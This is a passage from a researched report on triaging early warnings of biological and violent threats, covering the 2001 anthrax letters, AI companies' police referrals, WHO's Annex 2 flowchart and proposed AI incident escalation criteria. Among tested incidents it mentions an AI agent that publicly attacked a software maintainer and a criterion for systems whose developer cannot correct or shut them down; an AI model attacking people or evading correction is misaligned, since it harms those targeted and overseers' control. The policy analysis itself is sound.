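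| October 2001 | The Senate | Hamilton sorting centre, New Jersey | Brentwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15th | An aide opens the letter; exposed staff start antibiotics | Stays open | Stays open |
| 18th | The affected office building is shut | Closes after tests confirm skin anthrax in a postal worker | Stays open; the head of the Postal Service gives a press conference there |
| 21st | | | Closes after tests confirm inhaled anthrax in a worker; Thomas Morris dies |
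| 22nd | | | Joseph Curseen dies |

CDC officials thought the risk at Brentwood was low because the envelope had been well sealed. A Canadian defence laboratory had shown in a study completed the month before that spores could escape from a sealed envelope, but the officials advising the Postal Service apparently had not seen it. The Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that the Postal Service had followed the CDC's advice and that health officials had underestimated the danger.

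Closing Brentwood on the 18th would probably not have saved Morris or Curseen, because both men had fallen ill by about the 16th. Antibiotics on the 15th, when Senate staff received them, might have saved them, as might a notice telling local doctors to treat any sick Brentwood worker as a possible anthrax patient. On the 18th, Morris saw a doctor who thought he had a virus. When he called emergency services on the 21st, he said he suspected anthrax. Hospital staff sent Curseen home the same day. Two other Brentwood workers with inhaled anthrax survived after doctors recognised the danger and treated them.

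### An explicit threat in Florida

A referral by Anthropic shows how quickly a company can pass on a warning that needs no interpretation. On 26 September 2026, a woman in Lee County, Florida, told Claude she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and the next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, and the company informed the police after an employee read it. Court records list a felony charge dated 30 September, four days after the first message. The woman told investigators she used Claude as a kind of diary and reportedly denied intending an attack (RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*).

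The reviewer in that case could see that the user had named a target and apparently a weapon. The target was the sheriff's office, which was also the obvious place to send the report. Under Florida law a written threat of a mass shooting can itself be a crime, so the police could make an arrest without first proving that she would have carried it out.

A reviewer with a dual-use case has none of these advantages. The invented grant application contains no threat, names no victim and describes research that is probably legal, and even a biologist couldn't tell from it what the user intended. If the suspect is in another country, the reviewer must also find an authority with the power and willingness to act. So the Florida referral is good evidence that Anthropic can act quickly on a plain threat, but little evidence of how it would handle an ambiguous biological project.

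Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The quoted passage doesn't require the harm to be imminent, so it leaves room for reporting a slow, uncertain threat. How Anthropic's staff apply the policy to such threats is not public.

### Four causes of delay

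Sometimes nobody recognises what the evidence means. This was the main problem at Kameido, as it had been with the food poisoning in The Dalles. The doctors who first saw Morris and Curseen also missed the danger, although an anthrax letter was front-page news in their city. An AI company has the same problem if the reviewer reading a conversation about an unfamiliar toxin has no training in biology. Lowering the threshold for referral would not help, because the reviewer would not notice anything wrong.

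OpenAI's employees recognised that Van Rootselaar's messages were alarming but disagreed about whether they were alarming enough to call the police. The company had a written test, but reasonable people can differ over what counts as "imminent" and "credible", and the company ultimately decided not to call. Public health has a simpler rule for a few diseases. Gomez and colleagues point out that the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report any case of smallpox or SARS. Officials still have to identify the disease, but they don't have to debate whether one patient is enough to report.

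A third cause of delay is uncertainty about whom to warn. Bush knew to report a suspected anthrax case to the county health department, and he reached its director within hours. OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police only after the shooting. The lack of such contacts was probably a minor factor in June 2025, since anyone can telephone the RCMP and the company had decided not to. Uncertainty about whom to tell may have mattered more at Kameido, where the officials who dealt with smells had no obvious reason to tell detectives about a refused inspection. The same problem affected the Canadian envelope study, whose result apparently never reached the people who needed it.

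At Brentwood, the authorities had recognised the anthrax and were already talking to each other, but they waited to start preventive treatment until a worker there was confirmed ill. That is a poor trigger because by the time a laboratory can confirm inhaled anthrax, the patient may be close to death. Bush had less evidence, but he reported his suspicion on the first day and let the laboratory confirm it while others prepared.

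An organisation needs to know why its warnings were late, because the remedies differ. A new hotline doesn't help if reviewers don't recognise the danger, and adding a biologist doesn't help much if managers can't agree on a threshold for reporting. A company with little incentive to report may also say it needs more evidence when it is unwilling to act.

### Could anyone have known at the time?

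A fair judgement of these decisions has to rely only on what the decision-makers knew at the time, and to count the similar warnings that came to nothing. Reading about the deaths makes it easy to call each decision a mistake. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who learn how an event turned out see that outcome as more predictable, and are largely unaware that the knowledge has influenced them.

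By that standard, the Kameido officials did fairly well. City residents often complain about smells, and hardly any of those smells come from a biological weapon, so it would have been unreasonable to refer every complaint to a microbiologist. The officials' failure to tell the police about the refused inspection and the mist is harder to excuse, but even those facts fitted an illegal factory better than an anthrax attack.

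The delay at Brentwood looks worse. Officials faced many false alarms that autumn, and American laboratories tested more than 120,000 samples for anthrax. Brentwood differed from nearly all of these cases because a letter that definitely contained anthrax had passed through the building. By 18 October, officials also had reason to doubt that sealed envelopes were safe, because the postal worker in New Jersey had been infected. They had already accepted the side effects of antibiotics for the Senate's staff. The delay can therefore be criticized based on what officials knew at the time, without relying on the later deaths.

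Tumbler Ridge is much harder to judge. Suppose that a referral costs $50,000, that it has an even chance of preventing the attack, and that each of eight lives is worth $10 million, as in the earlier examples. The expected-loss rule gives a threshold of 1 in 800, so OpenAI should have referred the account even if 700 others like it belonged to people who would never hurt anyone. But an even chance is optimistic for a household that the police had already visited. If the chance is 10 per cent, the threshold rises to 1 in 160.

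Nobody outside OpenAI can say which side of those thresholds the account was on, because the company has not published how many similar accounts it reviewed or what happened to their users. Its published total of referrals leaves out the cases it closed. OpenAI also lists ten emergency requests for user data between July and December 2025, and says it disclosed data in response to one. Those requests came from the authorities, so the figures don't include referrals that OpenAI made on its own initiative. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's equivalent report also leaves out such referrals.

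Even a record of what happened to each referred user would be hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware describes a man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI over messages about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges including written threats to kill and received eight years' probation. In another case, Anthropic told police about a user who had threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and claimed to have bought a rifle. The police neither arrested nor charged him. Neither outcome proves what the man would have done if he had not been reported, because a successful early intervention can look exactly like a false alarm.

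Some critics think the pressure to report has already gone too far. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned in The Straits Times that AI companies could become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) called for openness from the companies instead. Openness would at least help with the missing numbers, and a company could publish totals without exposing any conversations.

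OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the June 2025 account is weak evidence that the new criteria are better, because everyone who made it knew what the user had done. A fairer test would be to change the identifying details in the account's file, mix it with others the company flagged that month, and give them all to reviewers who don't know how any of the cases ended. The original decision would look like an avoidable mistake if the reviewers referred that file and a few dozen others, but it would be much easier to defend if they could catch it only by referring thousands.

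## Proposed triage procedures, tested on real cases

Public health officials have used a written procedure for reporting outbreaks since 2007, and researchers have measured how often it gives the right answer. Procedures for AI incidents are much newer, and their designers have done most of the testing.

### Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations are the binding rules under which countries report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). An earlier version covered only three diseases. The current version covers any event that may become an international emergency, including those involving chemical, biological or nuclear agents, according to *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*.

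National officials use a flowchart in Annex 2 to decide what to report. They must report even a single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events they answer four questions, which *Global Public Health Security* lists:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
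4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international trade or travel?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO. But under WHO's *IHR Brief 2*, officials must assess any event that may meet even one of the criteria.

Under the regulations, as set out in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), national authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 hours to notify WHO.

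Officials don't need to know what caused an outbreak, or whether anyone intended it, to report it. The salmonella outbreak in The Dalles happened long before these rules, but under them officials would probably have answered yes to two of the questions within weeks, because the outbreak was large and had no obvious source. They could have reported it without first settling whether it was sabotage.

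If an event doesn't qualify for notification, the flowchart in WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* labels it "Not notified at this stage", with an instruction to reassess when more information is available. This label suits a weak report better than "closed" because it shows later readers that the decision depended on what officials knew at the time.

Countries agreed to amend the regulations in June 2024. The amendments came into force in September 2025, a year after WHO (2024) formally notified governments of them, although the United States had rejected them. They kept the four questions, but for a country that lacks the information to complete the flowchart, they changed the wording from *may* consult WHO to *should* consult WHO. Annex 2 now also explicitly requires officials to use the flowchart for clusters of severe respiratory disease with an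 unknown or novel cause. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* also highlights a new, higher warning level called a pandemic emergency.

The regulations also address countries' fear of the consequences of reporting. WHO generally doesn't share a country's notification with other governments until it has declared an emergency. But if the country refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO should now tell other governments what it knows.

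### How well officials apply it

In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) sent ten invented events to the officials responsible for notification around the world and compared their answers with an expert panel's. According to Edelstein and colleagues, the officials correctly identified 80 per cent of the notifiable events but only 50 per cent of the non-notifiable ones. These figures are based on five notifiable and four non-notifiable events, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

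In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) tested Annex 2 of the regulations on historical outbreaks, with an expert panel as the standard. Annex 2 caught 95.6 per cent of the events that the panel judged WHO needed to hear about, but correctly excluded only 38 per cent of the others. Of the events it marked for notification, 35.5 per cent needed it.

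The likelihood ratios for these figures (see the earlier section on thresholds) show that Annex 2 is good at ruling events out but poor at identifying serious ones. A "notify" result is about 1.5 times (0.956 / 0.62) as likely for a notifiable event as for any other, so it is very weak evidence that an event is notifiable. A "don't notify" result is nearly nine times (0.38 / 0.044) as likely for a non-notifiable event as for a notifiable one.

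Edelstein and colleagues consider this acceptable while few notifications reach WHO. The numbers were small in the early years. The United States had 24 events on WHO's secure website by the end of 2011, about five a year, and half of them concerned influenza, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. An AI company couldn't apply the rule to its classifier flags as easily. If 1 flag in 1,000 is real, a test with the same error rates would keep more than 60 per cent of the flags, and only about 1.5 in 1,000 of those would be real.

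Edelstein and colleagues recommend stricter definitions of "serious" and "unusual", and training for the officials who apply them. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, a later paper, suggests that officials do use the Annex 2 flowchart. Of the respondents who had notified WHO, 76 per cent based the decision mostly or completely on it. Five per cent of all respondents said they had at some point decided against notifying. One explained that officials had applied the flowchart too late, and another gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact".

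### Eight criteria for an AI incident

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, took the automatic list in Annex 2 as one of their models. Their framework is meant to decide whether an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through a flowchart that ends in one of three outcomes: *escalate*, which mobilises other countries; *alert*, which shares information or offers help; or *discard*, which means no international action. The eight criteria come in this order:

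1. Was AI a causal factor? If not, discard the incident. The assessor also records high, medium or low confidence in the answer.
2. Is the AI system in scope? The framework excludes no field of use.
3. Does an immediate trigger apply? Escalate if a model has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer can't confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.
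4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If so, assess the related incidents together.
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? If both, escalate.
6. Does the incident's spread across borders call for international coordination? If so, escalate. If the spread crosses borders but other countries don't need to act and the harm is reversible, issue an alert.
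7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. Was there a near miss that could have caused severe harm, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? If so, issue an alert. Otherwise discard.

The immediate trigger for weapons help is a *pre-harm trigger*, a rule that requires escalation before anyone has confirmed injury or damage. It would cover the case that the California and EU rules don't cover, in which a model gives a user dangerous biological help and nobody knows what the user did next. It doesn't apply to a request that the model refused, because the model must have provided the help.

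Clustering groups incidents that share a root cause. They must occur within about 30 days of each other if they share a technical cause, such as a common model, within about 60 days if they share a context, such as the same pattern of use or the same adversary, and within about 90 days if different models show the same harmful behaviour. These windows look short for biology, since Anthropic found its five cases over nine months. EU rules for banks group related computer failures over six months.

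A single developer can reliably match only technical causes, because the other two kinds of match require data from its competitors. Gomez and Machado argue more generally in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a trigger works only if it is clear who has which data at each stage.

Gomez and colleagues began with 27 candidate criteria and kept those that mattered to the decision, had a precedent in other fields and were practical to apply. They dropped intent because it is hard to establish during triage and doesn't change what other countries need to do.

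The framework's most cautious estimate is for permanent damage. The assessor estimates the share of the damage that is irreversible, from 0 to 1, starting with the highest value consistent with the first reports. Gomez and colleagues take this reasoning from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping an option open has value in itself when better information may arrive later. If an assessor rates an incident as minor too early, other countries may lose their chance to respond.

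### The ten-incident test

Gomez and colleagues then ran ten documented incidents through the flowchart, along with variants in which they changed a detail such as the number of countries affected.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage using Claude; mass sexual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; disinformation planted in AI training data |
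| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | The alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's failure to warn police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting |

The framework worked best on severe incidents with a clear beginning and an obvious role for AI, such as the espionage case. It worked poorly when many people were each harmed slightly. Gomez and colleagues call the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm, because its upper levels describe tangible damage.

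They also explain the deepfake result in two ways. In one passage, they attribute it to the severity criterion, applied to the whole cluster. In another, they say the incident never reached level 4 and escalated because it had spread across borders. Both explanations lead to the same outcome, but if the designers can justify it in two ways, assessors under time pressure may well reach different outcomes.

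The military case raises a similar doubt. The framework as written excludes no field of use, yet in the test the targeting systems were out of scope because they were military. Gomez and colleagues say this exclusion was deliberate and ask whether such cases should at least be recorded.

They acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every type of risk and that other assessors might judge them differently. They recommend exercises with a wider range of participants. For biological misuse, the more serious gap is that none of the five escalations came from the weapons trigger. The only biological case in the test was the ricin plot, and the framework discarded it.

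### Two discards that matter for early reports

The ricin plot failed the triage test because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That result is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the criteria, which let an assessor discard an incident only with medium or high confidence that AI played no part. If confidence is low, the case stays open while someone tries to find out, and "unknown" seems a clear example of low confidence.

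If investigators found that a chatbot had given the accused expert-level help with the toxin, the weapons trigger would also apply, and the result would change from discard directly to escalate, skipping alert. Since one finding could change the result that much, the case should have a deadline for establishing whether the chatbot gave such help.

Annex 2 and the EU's code of practice both require less certainty about causes. The code lets a company report an incident when a causal link is reasonably likely or, if someone has died, when a link is suspected.

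The Tumbler Ridge result follows the rules more closely. When Gomez and colleagues assessed the case in April 2026, ChatGPT appeared to be a place where someone could have noticed the danger, not a cause of it. In November, Mother Jones published conversations about an ammunition device that make a causal role more plausible. Under Annex 2, officials would now reassess the case, but the flowchart for AI incidents has no step for reopening a discarded case.

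Both results make some sense for a framework that allocates international attention, since a local poisoning or a school shooting doesn't necessarily require help from abroad. A company that used the criteria for its own triage would need to ask about AI's role last, and use the answer only to decide whether the case also counts as an AI incident.

### The criteria applied to a harder case

Gomez and colleagues published their framework a month before Anthropic's classifier blocked the grant application for research on a mosquito-borne virus, so they didn't test it on this case. We apply their criteria to the case below as an illustration, and the outcome is not one of their results.

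AI was clearly involved, since Claude helped build the relay platform and later edit the project's written results. How much it contributed to the research is unknown. The case therefore passes the first criterion with low confidence.

The framework as written keeps the case, but an assessor who followed the exclusion used in the ten-incident test might discard it here as out of scope, because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

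The weapons trigger is the hardest to assess. The classifier blocked the grant application, so Claude gave no help with that part. But Anthropic couldn't see much of the platform's traffic, and a competitor's model may have answered what Claude refused. Even with complete logs, an assessor would have to decide whether the project was a weapon or a vaccine, which depends on what the researchers meant to do with it. Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their criteria, but an assessor can't apply the word "weapon" without judging intent. The trigger also allows only a yes or no answer, and nobody outside the project knows which is correct.

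If the assessor answers no, they next apply the pattern criterion. The relay platform served dozens of scientists, and Anthropic dealt with several similar cases that May, so there is a good argument for treating them as a cluster. But clustering adds up confirmed harm, and none of these cases has any, so it doesn't change the result. Without confirmed harm, the case also triggers none of the questions about severity, spread and irreversible harm.

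The remaining criterion covers near misses. Other developers were exposed to the same relay platform, which favours an alert, but it is doubtful that a blocked grant application was a *closely averted* disaster. Gomez and colleagues also limit this criterion to dangers that the immediate triggers don't cover, because they say the weapons trigger already covers biological threats. A biological case that is too uncertain for the weapons trigger could therefore meet neither criterion.

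The case could end in any of the three outcomes, depending on how the assessor reads these points. Anthropic informed other AI laboratories and government authorities, which is closest to an alert. The framework would lead to that outcome more reliably if assessors could answer "unknown" on the weapons trigger and that answer produced a provisional alert with a review date. Similarly, under the amended health regulations, countries should consult WHO about events they can't yet classify.

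### A score out of 100

Klycheva, James and colleagues, in *OSINT BioGovernance Tool*, take a more numerical approach. They wrote the paper for a hackathon, a short competition, run with the research group Apart Research, and it has not gone through peer review. It uses public information to rank biological near misses by urgency. An analyst gives an event five ratings from 1 to 5:

- hazard, or how dangerous the agent is
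- exposure, or how realistically it could reach people
- capability, or how easily someone could make or use it, especially with AI
- vulnerability, or how weak the safeguards are
- detection and response deficit, or how poorly the authorities could notice and react

If S is the sum of the ratings, the score is

(S − 5) / 20 × 100.

Scores up to 29 are low, 30 to 59 moderate, 60 to 84 high, and 85 or more critical. Each rating point adds five points to the score. Ratings that total 17 give a score of 60 (high), and ratings that total 16 normally give 55 (moderate).

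Two analysts can easily rate the same item differently, one giving it a 3 and the other a 4. Suppose an analyst gets each rating right half the time and is otherwise one point too high or too low with equal chance. An event whose correct sum is 17 would then score 16 or below about 38 per cent of the time. More than a fifth of all possible combinations of ratings add up to 16 or 17, the totals on either side of the boundary. Many events will therefore get "priority monitoring" or only "active surveillance" depending on who rated them.

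A special rule makes some of the jumps larger. If capability is at least 4, and either vulnerability or the response deficit is also at least 4, the score can't fall below 60. The rule is meant to keep low ratings elsewhere from hiding a dangerous combination, and it means that a sum of 16 is sometimes high. But it also makes the score sensitive to small disagreements. For an event with 4 for capability, 4 for vulnerability and 1 for everything else, the formula gives 30 and the rule raises it to 60. If a second analyst rates capability 3 instead, the rule no longer applies and the score is 25, so a one-point disagreement moves the event from high to low, skipping the moderate band.

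Adding the ratings causes a different problem. An agent with the lowest hazard rating still scores 80 if the other four ratings are 5, even though a harmless agent is not an emergency, however poor the safeguards. The expected-loss rule multiplies its terms, so if any term is near zero, the result is too.

For early reports, the tool's most important omission is a rating of whether the report is true. An anonymous rumour of a laboratory leak gets the same score as a confirmed report of the same leak. The tool defines a *warning shot* as a near miss that reveals a real weakness, which excludes false alarms. An analyst therefore has to decide whether a report is true, the hardest question in triage, before using the tool.

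Klycheva and colleagues acknowledge many of the limits. Their team had little experience of biological threats, they used Claude to help estimate the scores, and the dashboard holds 21 past events instead of live data. They report checking the results themselves but had no independent measure of urgency to compare the scores with. The five headings could still serve as a checklist. If a team uses the score, two people should rate each event separately, and a more senior reviewer should review the event if their ratings fall on different sides of a boundary.

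The paper's historical finding may be more useful than its formula. Klycheva and colleagues traced 21 events through six stages, from the incident to a rule that authorities enforce. Most stopped at the third stage, where an official body investigates but nothing binding follows. The events are a selected sample, but the pattern matches The Dalles and Kameido, where officials investigated and then did not pursue the matter further.

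### Warning levels fixed in advance

Another proposal is to set intermediate warning levels before anyone sees the evidence. It came from a debate about model evaluations, not reports about users. In 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos 5 had crossed its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons. It introduced protections against both kinds anyway. A year earlier it had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model required them. In both cases the company had no rule for deciding what to do between its official thresholds.

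The argument for intermediate levels is that it is harder to show that a model can help someone build a novel weapon from start to finish than to show that it can't. Proving that it can takes evidence about every step, and nobody can ethically run that test, whereas a single missing or uncertain step is enough to argue the opposite. Inconclusive evidence therefore tends to lead to a finding that the threshold was not crossed, even if everyone involved is honest. Intermediate levels would depend on things a company can measure, such as how long volunteers take to finish one difficult step with the model's help, or how often a person has to correct it. Crossing a level would trigger a protection that the company had already promised.

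Individual reports have the same imbalance. A reviewer who wants to close a file can nearly always find something missing, such as a laboratory, a purchase or a motive. Suppose a company wrote down these levels for its own files:

| Evidence | Action promised in advance |
|---|---|
| A blocked request that the user's other work doesn't explain | Keep the logs; a biologist reads them within a day |
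| The same, and the user has hidden their identity or appears to have physical samples | Restrict biological help; search for linked accounts; warn other developers if the user may move |
| Signs of a target, or of materials with no innocent use | Contact the police the same day |

These levels are invented, but they show the idea's main advantage, which is that the reviewer no longer has to prove an attack before anyone responds. A manager who wants to skip a step also has to give a reason. In Anthropic's bird flu case, the hidden location and the probable virus samples would have put the report in the middle row without anyone having to judge the researcher's motives.

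The proposal gives no specific levels, so there is nothing to test yet. Every extra level adds a boundary like the ones that caused trouble for the hackathon score, although a mistake does less harm when the next action up is only slightly stronger. People who learned the levels could try to stay below them, so a company might publish the principle and keep the details private. The company could also change the levels when they became inconvenient, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5's risk rating. A promise made in advance is more credible if an outsider has a dated copy.

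### Playbooks and exercises

Several recent publications plan for what happens after people agree there is an emergency. Chatham House, a London policy institute, recommends that international bodies keep ready-made agreements for situations such as the use of AI-enabled biological weapons, because improvising would probably take too long. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes that decision-makers define in advance what harm they will accept and which emergency powers they will use beyond that point. It also advises governments to use an established technical channel before publicly blaming anyone abroad. That advice would suit the relay platform case, where a private question about the military institute might have produced either an innocent explanation or an informative refusal to give one.

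The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes expert discussions about red lines and the institutions needed to respond to serious incidents. The two depend on each other because red lines define unacceptable risks, and records of real incidents show where those lines are badly drawn. The Future Society has also suggested separate names for a contained *incident*, a fast-moving *emergency* and a large-scale *crisis*, and a flagged conversation usually comes before all three.

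Computer security is further ahead with practical exercises. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. It developed the playbook partly through two *tabletop exercises*, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. Participants can discover that nobody has the right telephone number or that two people each thought the other was in charge.

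Exercises are much worse at measuring false alarms, because participants know the emergency is supposed to be real. Haustein and colleagues avoided this problem by including events that the officials should not have reported. An exercise for AI companies could do the same by mixing the student's grant application with a few real threats and many harmless files, and counting what each team escalated. If several companies received the same files, the exercise would also show how much the decision to escalate depends on which company a user chooses.

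### The procedures compared

The table compares the procedures for an early, ambiguous report. The Annex 2 figures come from tests on disease outbreaks and would not apply to chatbot conversations.

| | Annex 2 | Framework of Gomez and colleagues | Score of Klycheva and colleagues | Intermediate warning levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | One case of a listed disease, or two yes answers out of four | A causal role for AI, plus an immediate trigger, severe harm, cross-border effects or a near miss | Five ratings; nothing on whether the report is true | A measurement that crosses a level fixed in advance |
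| Unknown AI involvement | Makes no difference | Rules keep the case open; the ricin plot was discarded in the test | No separate treatment | Doesn't arise in model evaluations; undecided for reports about users |
| Time limit | 48 hours to assess, then 24 hours to notify | No deadline in the flowchart | None | None |
| Who decides | National officials notify; WHO's director-general declares an emergency | Left open | The analyst | The developer |
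| Closing and reopening | "Not notified at this stage"; reassess with new information | No route back from a discard | Low scores get routine review | Not specified |
| Testing | Caught 80 to 96 per cent of notifiable events; correctly excluded 38 to 50 per cent of others | Ten incidents, assessed by its designers | 21 past events, scored by its designers | None |
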